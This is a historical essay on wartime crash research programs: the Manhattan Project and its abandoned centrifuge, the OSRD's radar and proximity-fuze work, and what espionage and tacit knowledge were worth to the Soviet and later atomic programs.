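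The 8% of spending that went to research understates how much the project depended on scientists. Their salaries were low compared with the cost of a factory, but the supply of outstanding people was almost fixed. The United States had many of them because it had a large network of well-funded universities and because Hitler had driven Jewish scientists out of Europe. Radar and other war research competed for the same people, and Los Alamos was still short of physicists in late 1944. Ord thinks no country could have gained many more elite scientists during those six and a half years, whatever it paid.

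The project's research required grind as well as insight, and its factory work required some insight too. Gosling describes much of the work behind the bombs as extremely tedious, including long series of measurements. Implosion required a great many experiments as well as calculations. At Hanford, where most of the work was construction, the engineers learned what to do from a physicist's quick diagnosis.

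### The abandoned centrifuge

Early in the war, many scientists considered the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas very fast to separate the heavier form from the lighter, the best hope for enriching uranium. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012).

By fall 1942 the centrifuge's prospects had worsened. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, was getting only 60% of the predicted separation from his experimental machine. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* reports that even a small plant might need 25,000 machines instead of 6,000. The full-scale model also vibrated badly and kept breaking down. The project's leaders cut the work back to limited research that November, and Groves ended it in January 1944.

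After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work, and Ord puts the centrifuges' efficiency at about 50 times that of the other methods. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues solved the main problems in the early 1950s. According to Wellerstein, the researcher R. Scott Kemp argues that their solutions used engineering that predated the Manhattan Project. On this view, the wartime team failed because it settled on a basic design too early and then made only small changes to it, not because it lacked materials or manufacturing skill.

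Wellerstein also points out that the Manhattan Project, though famous for trying everything, usually gave each method to one laboratory under one leading scientist. If that scientist chose the wrong approach, nobody else was working on the same problem from a different starting point. A good method could therefore fail because its only team couldn't make it work, even though the project had other methods to fall back on.

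Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* complicates the view that the gas centrifuge did not work. Army records show that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and that pilot units had achieved nearly the enrichment that theory predicted. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, likewise describes the technology as "still-immature" when the United States gave it up.

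Even if the centrifuge was close to working when Groves ended the work, a plant would have come too late to help. Gaseous diffusion took about 19 months to go from site preparation to production, so a centrifuge plant begun in January 1944 and built at the same speed would have started up in August 1945. The better opportunity was in 1940 or 1941, when a second team with a different design would have cost very little money. But that team would have needed more of the scarce physicists, and nobody can say whether it would have found Zippe's solutions in time.

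The decision also had effects long after the war. Gaseous diffusion worked, so American officials saw little reason to return to a method that the project had rejected under a wartime deadline.

### Project-management rules

Lenfle uses the project to criticize the standard view of project management, in which a project has a defined goal, a fixed schedule, a budget and quality requirements. Groves could not draw up a reliable plan because much of the necessary knowledge did not exist. He wrote that he had decided almost at once to "abandon completely all normal orderly procedures" in developing the plants. DuPont designed and built the Hanford plant and developed its components while scientists were still doing the underlying research. Los Alamos reorganized whenever its priorities changed.

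Groves also preferred a quick decision to a good one. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none. They ranked a helium-cooled reactor first. By the following February DuPont had concluded that a water-cooled one would be better and switched to it. The mistake did little harm because construction at Hanford had not begun.

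In other respects the project was quite conventional. Norris stresses that it had a single clear objective, short lines of command and one man with full authority, all in the tradition of the Army Corps of Engineers. Before his appointment Groves had overseen more than $8 billion of military construction, about four times the cost of the bomb. Secrecy also spared him most of the political argument that such spending would have caused in peacetime.

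Lenfle does not think that these wartime conditions limit the lessons of the case. Norris, who is more cautious, warns that overlapping research, development and production does not always work. During the Cold War, congressional committees blamed the practice for billions of dollars wasted on defective planes, missiles and tanks. He adds that the Manhattan Project faced a large engineering problem with sound but untested theory behind it. With weaker theory, the money spent on early construction would have been at much greater risk.

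### The schedule and its forecasts

The first test came 1,033 days after Groves's appointment. It is harder to estimate how much time the crash program saved, because there was no ordinary atomic bomb project in those years to compare it with. Lenfle's plausible guess is that managers with more time would have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would then have taken years longer.

The project did not finish earlier than was forecast at the time. The MAUD Committee's two-year estimate would have meant a bomb in 1943. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that one was possible in 1944, and that December he changed this to the first half of 1945. Only the National Academy's May 1941 warning that a bomb would not come before 1945 proved right.

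The cost forecasts were much less accurate than the time forecasts. The MAUD Committee estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The bomb took about twice as long as the committee had expected. The United States built several plants where the British had proposed one, which accounts for part of the extra cost but also kept the delay from growing.

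Forecasts became accurate only once the plants were running or nearly complete. In August 1944 Groves promised the army's chief of staff a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August and dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Ord finds it remarkable that two such different programs finished almost together, and partly credits careful timetabling. However, the plutonium bomb had already passed its test three weeks before Hiroshima, so the programs finished further apart than the dates of the attacks suggest.

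## Radar and the proximity fuze

Bush's agency, the OSRD, managed the early atomic research as one of dozens of wartime programs. Two of the others were microwave radar and the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell as it passes close to an aircraft. In both, researchers could build a trial version, see almost at once whether it worked, and change the design, without needing a giant factory first.

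### How the OSRD worked

In 1940 the US government paid for little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how Bush and a few other science administrators changed that by persuading President Roosevelt in June to set up a research committee, which became part of the OSRD a year later. The eight-member committee had no precedent to follow, and at its first meeting it decided to hire universities and companies instead of opening its own laboratories. By the end of the war the OSRD had spent $536 million, less than a third of what the atomic bomb cost, on more than 2,500 contracts.

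Project ideas came from the agency's own scientists, the armed forces and Allied governments. A section of specialists turned each idea into a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the request was urgent. He backed a project only if it could help win the war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars.

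To find researchers quickly, the committee spent the summer of 1940 surveying universities' staff and facilities. It preferred groups that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment to start, and it made little effort to save money or spread it widely. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23% of the agency's research spending.

The standard contract named a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researcher. The agency could review a project within a week, while a typical grant today takes more than a year. Contractors nearly always began under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Contracts were short, often six months, and both sides understood that the agency would extend them if the work went well. But several companies refused to sign while the government kept sole power to decide who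 would own the patents on their inventions, and the agency gave way after long negotiations.

The OSRD often paid for parallel approaches. Its malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. It produced chloroquine, which became an important drug after the war but came too late to help during it. After tests in 1943 showed that atabrine was safe, troops took that instead. It had already been on sale before the war. Rival projects could also delay each other. Companies were reportedly slower to build plants for natural penicillin because the OSRD was also paying for work on a synthetic version.

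The OSRD also sent scientists to the front with new equipment, because military testers working without expert help sometimes misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from a trial. The scientists trained users, fixed early faults and reported back on what the forces needed.

### The magnetron and the Radiation Laboratory

A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and picks up the echo. Radio waves travel about 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns after that time has come from an object 164 yards away. To find the object's direction, the operator sweeps the beam and sees where the echo is strongest. A narrower beam gives a more accurate direction, and for an antenna of a given size, shorter waves make a narrower beam. An antenna for 10-centimeter waves can be a fifteenth as wide as an antenna for 1.5-meter waves and produce an equally narrow beam, which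 makes it much easier to fit into an aircraft.

The US Navy's first production radar, which used longer waves, took about seven years to go from proposal to installation in peacetime. *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the OSRD's official history, traces it to 1933, when Leo Young of the Naval Research Laboratory proposed using radio pulses to detect ships and aircraft. The laboratory received $100,000 for the work in 1935 and had a set working at sea in April 1937. The navy tried improved models on two battleships, ordered six production sets after successful trials in early 1939, and installed them in 1940.

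American researchers spent the summer of 1940 trying to build a microwave radar, which uses waves of 10 centimeters or less, but they had no tube that could generate strong enough pulses. British physicists under Mark Oliphant at Birmingham had already developed one, the cavity magnetron, which was the first tube powerful enough for radar at wavelengths below 50 centimeters. A British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought a magnetron to the United States that fall to trade for American technology, and showed it to American microwave specialists on the last weekend of September.

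Six weeks later, on 10 November, research began at MIT's new Radiation Laboratory, several months before MIT had a final contract. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists. By January 1941 they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The staff eventually grew to nearly 4,000.

The laboratory started so fast partly because others had already solved the hardest problems. It took the pulse method from the earlier radars and the magnetron from Britain. American researchers could get no further without such a tube, but nobody can say how long they would have taken to invent one themselves, so the time saved is unknown.

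Even with this start, the American forces received no microwave sets before 1942, more than a year after the laboratory opened. Its scientists had expected to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies knew how to make the parts, and those that did were busy with other war orders. Companies ended up sending engineers to MIT to learn about each device and design a version they could produce. The laboratory and its model shop built sets for the most urgent needs, worth $25 million in total, or less than 1% of the $3 billion of radar equipment the forces had received by July 1945.

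The OSRD kept most of the work on microwave radar in one laboratory at MIT instead of setting up rival laboratories. The MIT laboratory improved one design after another and contributed to more than 100 systems. When someone suggested dividing it among several universities, the agency decided this would make it less efficient. Gross and Sampat think this step-by-step approach suited radar because the underlying science was fairly mature and the parts of a radar system were hard to develop separately.

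### A radio inside a shell

Anti-aircraft gunners in 1940 fired about 2,500 shells for each plane they brought down. A direct hit was very unlikely, so they set a timer to explode each shell near the target. Small errors in the estimated range or the timer could move the explosion by hundreds of feet.

A proximity fuze replaces the timer with a small radio. The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which Johns Hopkins University set up for the project in 1942, later described how it worked. The fuze sends out radio waves as the shell flies, and an aircraft reflects some of them back. The outgoing and returning waves combine to make a ripple that grows stronger as the shell approaches the aircraft. At about 70 feet, the ripple is strong enough to trip an electronic switch and explode the shell.

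The main difficulty was building a radio that could survive being fired from a gun. British researchers already had a circuit that could detect an aircraft. The shell accelerated at 20,000 times the force of gravity, so a glass tube weighing an ounce pressed down with a force of more than 1,000 pounds. Most ordinary radio tubes failed at 10 to 50 times gravity. The shell also spun nearly 500 times a second.

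In August 1940 the physicist Merle Tuve took charge of the work, and his group became known as Section T. Most experts advised him to settle for a rocket fuze, because rockets accelerate much more gently than shells. According to Porter's *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes*, Tuve and his colleague Richard Roberts first wanted to check whether the experts were right. The group dropped small hearing-aid tubes from the roof of a three-story building and spun one in a centrifuge lent by Jesse Beams, where it withstood more than 20,000 times gravity. These tests cost almost nothing and removed the main reason for giving up on a shell fuze.

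The engineer R. D. Mindlin, who had just investigated the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, also helped by calculating how much acceleration various shapes and materials could withstand inside a tube. Porter says this "largely solved" the problem of designing the tube's structure. It presumably also saved the group from building many designs that would have broken.

Section T investigated fuzes triggered by sound, light and static electricity as well as radio. Sound-triggered fuzes failed because a projectile in flight is louder than the distant plane. Light-sensitive fuzes worked only by day, and their cells could not withstand the projectile's spin. By mid-1941 the group was working only on the radio fuze for shells and had passed its bomb and rocket fuzes to the National Bureau of Standards.

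| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 1941 | Radio transmitter alone, fired from a small naval gun | Signal heard in flight and after landing |
| 8 May 1941 | Seven 5-inch shells fired over water | Signals heard from two, possibly three |
| Summer 1941 | First fuzes fired over water | Many duds and early bursts, a few correct ones |
| 29 January 1942 | Fuzes made by pilot-plant workers | 52% worked |
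| April 1942 | Shells fired at a small plane hung from a balloon | Aircraft set off the fuzes for the first time |
| August 1942 | Cruiser *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled planes | All available targets destroyed |
| 5 January 1943 | Cruiser *Helena* in combat near Guadalcanal | Japanese bomber shot down |

Howeth, who was aboard the *Cleveland*, recalls in *The Proximity Fuze* (1963) that four shells destroyed all three planes early on the first day. Porter remembers the trial running into a second day and using slightly under a dozen shells. Either way, this was a huge improvement on 2,500 shells per plane, although the targets did not return fire.

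The fuze took 28 months from the start of Section T to its first success in combat. The US Navy had considered an infrared fuze for a decade without managing to build one, and German researchers, who began before the war, had no proximity fuze in service when it ended.

### Two days from one test to the next

Section T could learn quickly because it could recover the shells it fired. Its crews fired almost straight up, so the shells landed base first in a nearby field, where the crews dug them out with posthole diggers. A simple gauge in each shell, made of steel balls and a strip of lead, recorded the forces of firing and landing separately, so engineers could tell whether a part had broken in the gun or on landing.

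At the height of the program the crews often fired and recovered more than 600 shells a day. On their record day they fired 785 and found 770. They had four recovery fields and could fire into two while digging in the other two.

Porter says getting from one test to the next "consistently took two days". In that time the engineers examined the recovered fuzes, decided on a change and telephoned it to the Crosley Corporation, the main manufacturer. Crosley adjusted its assembly line, made a new batch and sent it to Washington by rail. Section T's staff then fitted the fuzes into shells and drove them to the test field. At that rate a team could in principle test about 180 successive versions a year.

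Engineers could tell a good fuze design from a poor one by firing a small batch. Suppose they fire 20 fuzes and accept the design if at least 14 work. A design that works 80% of the time will pass about nine times in ten, while one that works half the time will pass about one time in 17. Every shell gave a result within minutes, whereas most volunteers in a vaccine trial never fall ill.

The proximity fuze is a partial exception to the pattern in the vaccine and reactor cases, where crash programs seemed to speed up everything except the experiments. Section T could not shorten a shell's flight, but it cut the time between firings and ran many of them at once. It also replaced some firings with quicker laboratory tests, such as spinning parts in a centrifuge to reproduce the acceleration of a gun. Engineers could soon check the centrifuge results by firing the same vacuum tube from a gun,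 whereas vaccine developers in 2020 had no comparable substitute for clinical trials.

Firing tests were quick, but they could not reveal that the first fuzes' dry batteries lasted only three or four months in storage in the South Pacific. Designing a battery that stayed inactive until the gun fired took much longer.

### A fuze that worked half the time

The navy had agreed to approve large-scale production once half the fuzes in a test worked. When 52% did so in January 1942, it committed $80 million to manufacturing. Research on the shell fuze had cost little more than $1 million by then.

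One of Tuve's rules for his staff, quoted by the naval history website NavWeaps, was "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection." Another was that the best job in the world was a total failure if it came too late. A fuze that failed to go off wasted one shell, and the gunners could fire another.

The navy seems to have gained most of the proximity fuze's benefit by using the first usable version instead of waiting for a better one. According to Howeth's figures for 1943, ships fired about 9,100 shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with timers, and the proximity-fuzed shells accounted for 51% of the hits. Each was therefore about three times as likely to hit as a timed shell, though gunners may have saved the new shells for better opportunities. If 70% of the proximity fuzes worked, as in a later test in 1942, a perfect fuze would have raised the advantage only to a little over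 four times.

Individual parts had to be much more reliable than the fuze as a whole. Each fuze had four or five tubes and failed if any of them did. If 98% of tubes worked, which was the target, about 90% of five-tube sets would work. If only 90% of tubes worked, about 59% of sets would.

Section T was far stricter about safety, because a shell that exploded as it left the gun could kill the crew. It allowed no more than one such explosion in a million rounds. To be 95% confident of meeting that standard through firing tests, engineers would have had to fire about three million shells without an early explosion, which would have taken nearly 14 years at 600 a day. Vaccine trials have the same difficulty with very rare side effects. Instead of relying on firing tests, Section T built several separate safety devices into each fuze and tested them individually. One was a switch that kept the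 firing circuit disabled until the spin of the shell had forced mercury out of a small chamber. Porter writes that no accidental explosion in service was traced to the fuzes.

### From the test field to the fleet

The fuze passed the navy's test after 17 months of work, and a ship first used it in combat 11 months later. Section T spent part of those 11 months finishing the safety devices, which the fuze needed before a ship could fire it. The rest went to further tests, starting production and shipping shells to the Pacific. Faster research could not have removed most of this delay, although the navy had already shortened it by hiring Crosley for pilot production in November 1941, before the fuze was reliable.

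Nobody could tell in advance which tube design would suit mass production. Section T had five companies develop tubes, and all five produced ones that could survive being fired from a gun. One company never got beyond laboratory quantities. Two others reached no more than 4,000 and 20,000 tubes a day, and a fourth made two million that varied too much to use. The fifth, eventually the main supplier, was making 260,000 a day by 1944. If Section T had relied on one company, as the Manhattan Project usually relied on one laboratory per method, it would probably have picked one that could not make enough usable tubes.

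Testing continued once the factories were running. In October 1942 the navy flew a tenth of each day's output from California back to Virginia and fired it. Changes on the production line sometimes caused a run of failures, for example from brittle glass, but test firings soon exposed these problems. American factories made about 22 million fuzes, and the cost per fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

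The largest test of radar and the fuze together came in the summer of 1944, when Germany launched V-1 flying bombs at London. Section T had prepared by hanging a full-size model of the V-1 between two towers in New Mexico and firing shells past it to find the best version of the fuze. British and American gunners on the English coast used the fuze with the SCR-584 microwave radar and an electrical aiming computer. Over the last four weeks of the attacks, the share of targets they destroyed rose from 24% to 79%. Baxter thinks it is impossible to divide the credit among the three devices.

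The armies waited longer than the navy for permission to use the fuze. Allied commanders feared that Germany would find an unexploded shell, copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers, so they allowed ships and coastal guns to fire it only over water. Factories began making fuzes for the armies in November 1943, but the commanders did not release them for general use on land until December 1944. Because this delay was deliberate, improvements in research or production would not have shortened it.

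### Why Section T succeeded, and how far the lesson applies

German researchers worked on at least 30 different proximity fuzes and were still pursuing more than a dozen in 1944. Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, attributes their failure to organization, since competing groups divided the work and military leaders did not make clear what they needed. The people who ran Section T's research could also spend money, and the same group followed the fuze from the laboratory to quality control in the factories. In September 1941 Tuve demanded that officers offer advice without being asked, because civilians could not foresee every problem in combat. The contrast in results is real, but Allard and Porter both had reason to think well of the program, since Allard's essay appeared in APL's own journal and Porter worked on the fuze.

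The OSRD had advantages a peacetime agency would lack. Gross and Sampat mention its practically unlimited budget, Bush's direct access to the president, and scientists who had friends and relatives at the front. It also drew on existing science. Bush's deputy Conant believed that the time for basic research is before a crisis. Some of the OSRD's medical trials used prisoners and people in institutions, which regulators would not allow today.

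*Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) also points out that the armed forces were the main users of the OSRD's inventions and could change their own practices to fit them. For example, commanders could order the training of thousands of radar operators. Technology to limit climate change, by contrast, has to suit millions of private buyers around the world, many of whom already own equipment that works.

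Gross and Sampat consider the OSRD a better model for emergencies that raise many research problems at once. They argue that the US response to COVID-19 focused too much on vaccines, and that a central agency could also have directed work on treatments, tests and ways to limit the spread. But they acknowledge that research is now spread across far more universities and companies than in 1940, and that American agencies have already adopted several of the OSRD's methods. So a new OSRD would probably add less than the original did.

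## The Soviet bomb and what knowledge was worth to followers

Five countries tested atomic bombs between 1945 and 1964, and four of them began their full-scale programs knowing that a bomb could be built. These four ran follower programs, which try to reproduce something another party has achieved or is pursuing. The engineers of Section T had to fire shells to find out whether a radio could survive inside one. A follower starts with that kind of answer, and sometimes has stolen documents or experienced staff as well. The national atomic programs therefore give a rough measure of how much it helps to know that a goal is possible, to know which routes lead to it, and to have people who have already done the work themselves.

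### Proof that a bomb was possible

Before 1945 no government could tell whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how many factories it would need. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays, whether or not it wins. A government that spent too little would lose the money and have no weapon.

Soviet leaders at first assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, sent a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that Briggs had put in his safe in Washington. Moscow was also slow to act on it. *Physics Today* reports that scientists welcomed its advice, but Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, was not interested. The government did not order uranium research to resume until 28 September 1942,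 about a year later. Germany had invaded in June 1941, which surely explains part of the delay.

Even then the work was not a crash program. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed a laboratory that had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. That September, after a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, he complained to Beria that the Soviet effort was still "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944).

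The destruction of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin after the documents had failed to. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, his government set up a special committee to run the project and gave Kurchatov almost unlimited powers. Stalin wanted a bomb by 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum. A successful test could also persuade another country. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, many people in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. Two years later, the French government committed itself to building a bomb.

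Followers also knew that the difficulties had solutions. Ord suggests that if American scientists had foreseen the plutonium problem of 1944 much earlier, they might have given up on plutonium. Soviet scientists learned of the problem and its solution at about the same time, so they never had to decide whether to give up.

### Errors in reactor research

To make plutonium from natural uranium, a reactor needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons so that they split more nuclei. The uranium must also be spaced through the moderator in a lattice of lumps, because an even mixture cannot sustain a chain reaction. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, working in the United States, saw in July 1939 that an even mixture was a poor choice, and Szilard thought of the lattice a few days later.

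German scientists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and rejected it. That left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They also did most of their experiments with uranium in layers. They first tried a lattice in February 1945, more than five years after Szilard, and came very close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived.

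Soviet scientists correctly measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and published the result in 1940. But they considered only even mixtures of uranium and graphite, and calculated that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 they learned from spies that British and American scientists were designing reactors for natural uranium. They reconsidered the problem and almost at once found that they could use natural uranium by arranging it in a lattice of lumps within the graphite.

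British and American scientists made similar errors. The British mismeasured graphite, and the Americans spent two years considering the wrong kind of chain reaction for a uranium bomb, until each learned of the mistake from the other. A wrong measurement that rules something out is hard to discover from inside a program, because nobody has a reason to repeat it. The Soviet program also recovered after learning what foreign scientists had found, but Germany had no such source and never corrected its graphite measurement.

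The errors slowed the German program, but they were not the only reason it failed. Germany never committed resources on the American scale, and Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, mainly blame its choice of priorities and poor organization. Germany did not lack uranium, because it had occupied Belgium, which held more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate. The Soviet program, by contrast, would soon be short of uranium.

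### What the spies supplied

Ord lists the main pieces of information that reached Moscow.

| Date | Information |
|---|---|
| September 1941 | Summary of the MAUD report |
| Early 1942 | Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | A reactor could run on natural uranium |
| March 1943 | Reactors would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb |
| March 1945 | Implosion might be a useful technique |
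| September–October 1945 | Details of the plutonium bomb, from two spies at Los Alamos |

The list may be incomplete, since historians identified another Manhattan Project spy, Seborer, only in 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*).

Some of what the Soviet scientists needed was already in print. In 1940, American physicists had published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists used the paper only three years later, once spies had told them why plutonium mattered. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of its bomb project that left out the most sensitive details. The first release contained a sentence about the effect that had stalled the Hanford reactor, and officials removed that sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and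 noticed the deletion.

Stolen information also took work to use. At first, Kurchatov could not share the British reports with other scientists, according to The New York Review of Books. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told the journalist Andrew Higgins that his team had sketches but not all the calculations behind them. They repeated the American work to make sure the sketches were not disinformation (Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*). Their caution was reasonable, since Khariton said that the American ideas about the hydrogen bomb that spies later passed on were "all wrong", though the spies did not know it.

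The information also saved the Soviet program money. The Americans had paid for several routes because they could not tell which would work. MacKenzie reports that Soviet managers knew a plutonium bomb had worked, so they felt safe concentrating on plutonium first and did not try to enrich uranium, the more expensive route, as quickly.

### Uranium and the Soviet schedule

Kovalchuk and colleagues report that Kurchatov's laboratory opened in April 1943 with 20 kilograms of uranium. Ord puts the whole country's stock at a couple of tons. That national stock might have been enough for a heavy-water reactor, but the Soviet Union had hardly any heavy water. A graphite reactor would need about 50 tons of uranium.

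In July 1943 Kurchatov asked for 100 tons of uranium by the end of 1945. The following spring he reported that the laboratory had finished its theoretical research and could not start practical work without uranium. The government's plan for 1944 called for half a ton of uranium metal. At that rate, filling one graphite reactor would have taken a century.

In May 1945 Khariton went to Berlin with a team of physicists to investigate German atomic research. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Yulii Khariton*, he found 100 tons of uranium oxide there. Ord reports that Kurchatov credited captured German uranium with bringing the first plutonium-producing reactor forward by about a year. A single haul of raw material thus saved about as much time as all the spying did, by the lower estimates.

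The first Soviet reactor ran on Christmas Day 1946, with nearly 50 tons of uranium and 450 tons of graphite. By then the design of a much larger production reactor in the Urals, which Kurchatov had started in spring 1945, was well under way. The production reactor reached full power in June 1948. The plant that extracted its plutonium opened that December, and the plant that turned the plutonium into metal parts opened in February 1949. The plants had produced enough plutonium for one bomb by mid-1949, and the test took place on 29 August.

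The table divides the American and Soviet schedules at the same milestones, counting the American one from Groves's appointment and the Soviet one from the formation of the special committee in August 1945.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Full commitment to first chain reaction | 76 days | 492 days |
| First chain reaction to production reactor | 665 days | 545 days |
| Production reactor to bomb test | 292 days | 433 days |
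| Total | 1,033 days | 1,470 days |

The Soviet program took 437 days longer than the American one, and 416 of those days came before the first chain reaction, while it was still collecting and purifying uranium and graphite. The American figure for that stage understates the time needed, because it starts with Groves's arrival and the United States had already been ordering these materials. From the first chain reaction to the test, the two programs took about the same time, 957 days for the American and 978 for the Soviet.

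Soviet engineers had a detailed description of a working bomb throughout those 978 days and for more than a year before, while the Americans had invented theirs during their own program. One explanation is that building the reactor and plants and making the plutonium took about 32 months regardless of what the designers knew. Another is that the information saved time, but the Soviet Union lost as much time because the war had wrecked its industry. The order of events favors the first explanation, at least for the last year. The Soviet extraction plant opened six months after the reactor reached full power, whereas Hanford's was ready when the first uranium came out of the reactor. The bomb's plutonium parts were not finished until August 1949, the month of the test. Khariton suggested that plutonium was so scarce that the country had no bombs for two years after the test.

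### How much time the spying saved

Estimates of the time saved by espionage range from about one year to three. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, give about a year. Ord says the common estimate is one to two years. The historian David Holloway believes it was "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Khariton gave Higgins the highest figure, two or three years. He had little reason to exaggerate, since *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov, rejects the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb.

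The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, bases his estimate of two years saved mainly on the discovery of the plutonium route. Soviet scientists learned of it in March 1943 and would otherwise have read about it in the Smyth Report 29 months later. But they could not use all of those 29 months, because they had finished their theoretical work by spring 1944 and then needed uranium. If they had started the theory in August 1945, they could have done much of it during the 16 months they spent preparing the first reactor. On this reasoning, the early warning about plutonium saved less than two years by itself.

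Spying may also have helped the Soviet Union obtain uranium. Soviet physicists went looking for it in Germany in May 1945, three months before the Smyth Report, and they knew from the spies how much they needed it. If they would have missed the German uranium without that knowledge, the year credited to the uranium overlaps with the year others credit to the spying, and the two should not be added together.

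The description of the American bomb may have saved time at the end of the project. Khariton's team had been working on its own design, but after Hiroshima the government decided to copy the American one first because it was known to work. The physicist Peter Kapitsa objected in a letter to Stalin that the American way was "very long and expensive". The team tested its own design, which was smaller and twice as powerful, two years after the copy. Copying probably saved less than two years, because the team would have finished its own design sooner if it had not built the copy first. One to two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the time saved by all the espionage, though the higher figure depends on how long Soviet designers would have needed on their own.

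### Skills that documents did not contain

A follower may have accurate documents and still not know how to do the work. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that bomb programs depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. If so, each new program has to recreate much of that knowledge.

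The founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated this practical work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once the material was available. The first plan, in fall 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, though some of them were there to purify plutonium, which the plan had not included. Khariton made the same mistake even though he had a description of the American bomb. He asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

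| Country | Full program began | First test | Years | Help from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British research |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents, Smyth Report |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | A few scientists who had worked on producing the material |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training and some plant designs |

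Britain is the best test of how much tacit knowledge helped, because it was the only follower whose bomb designers had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. They could describe the finished bomb clearly but often did not know how to make its parts, since nobody in the group had worked on everything. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

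None of this shows that a shortage of skill determined when the followers finished. Britain had less money for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie concedes that the record doesn't separate the time spent designing a bomb from the time spent producing the material for it, and that nobody can tell how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. All these followers' first tests also seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the essential skills were so hard to recreate.

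The American laboratory at Livermore, which opened in September 1952, had access from the start to Los Alamos's documents and to the national stock of plutonium and uranium. Its first three tests still failed or disappointed, and it did not have a success until March 1955. Bomb design can therefore take years even when someone else supplies the material. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its failures are better evidence of how hard it is to develop a new design than of how hard it is to reproduce an old one.

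The hydrogen bomb gives another comparison, because every country that built one already had factories for the material and experience with atomic bombs. The United States took seven years from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, Britain took five, and China took three. The Soviet Union took four, or six counting to its first test of a bomb that got most of its power from fusion. Only France took longer than the United States, at eight years. American designers had doubted for years that their early ideas could work. Later programs did not have that doubt, and with the factories already built, knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible seems to have saved years.

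### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only published sources, to find out how much of the difficulty lay in the design. Officials called this the Nth Country Experiment because they wanted to know how easily an unspecified additional country could build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) published newly declassified records of the experiment.

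Three physicists took part, usually two at a time. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give away an answer. They proposed tests on paper, and in April 1967 they presented a final design for a hypothetical explosion. Experts at the laboratory concluded that it would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

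Comparing the three physicists with the thousands of people Los Alamos had needed exaggerates how much easier design had become. The three never had to make anything, so the experiment did not test the manual skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They thought their main advantages over the wartime scientists were knowing that a bomb could be built and having two decades of published research to read.

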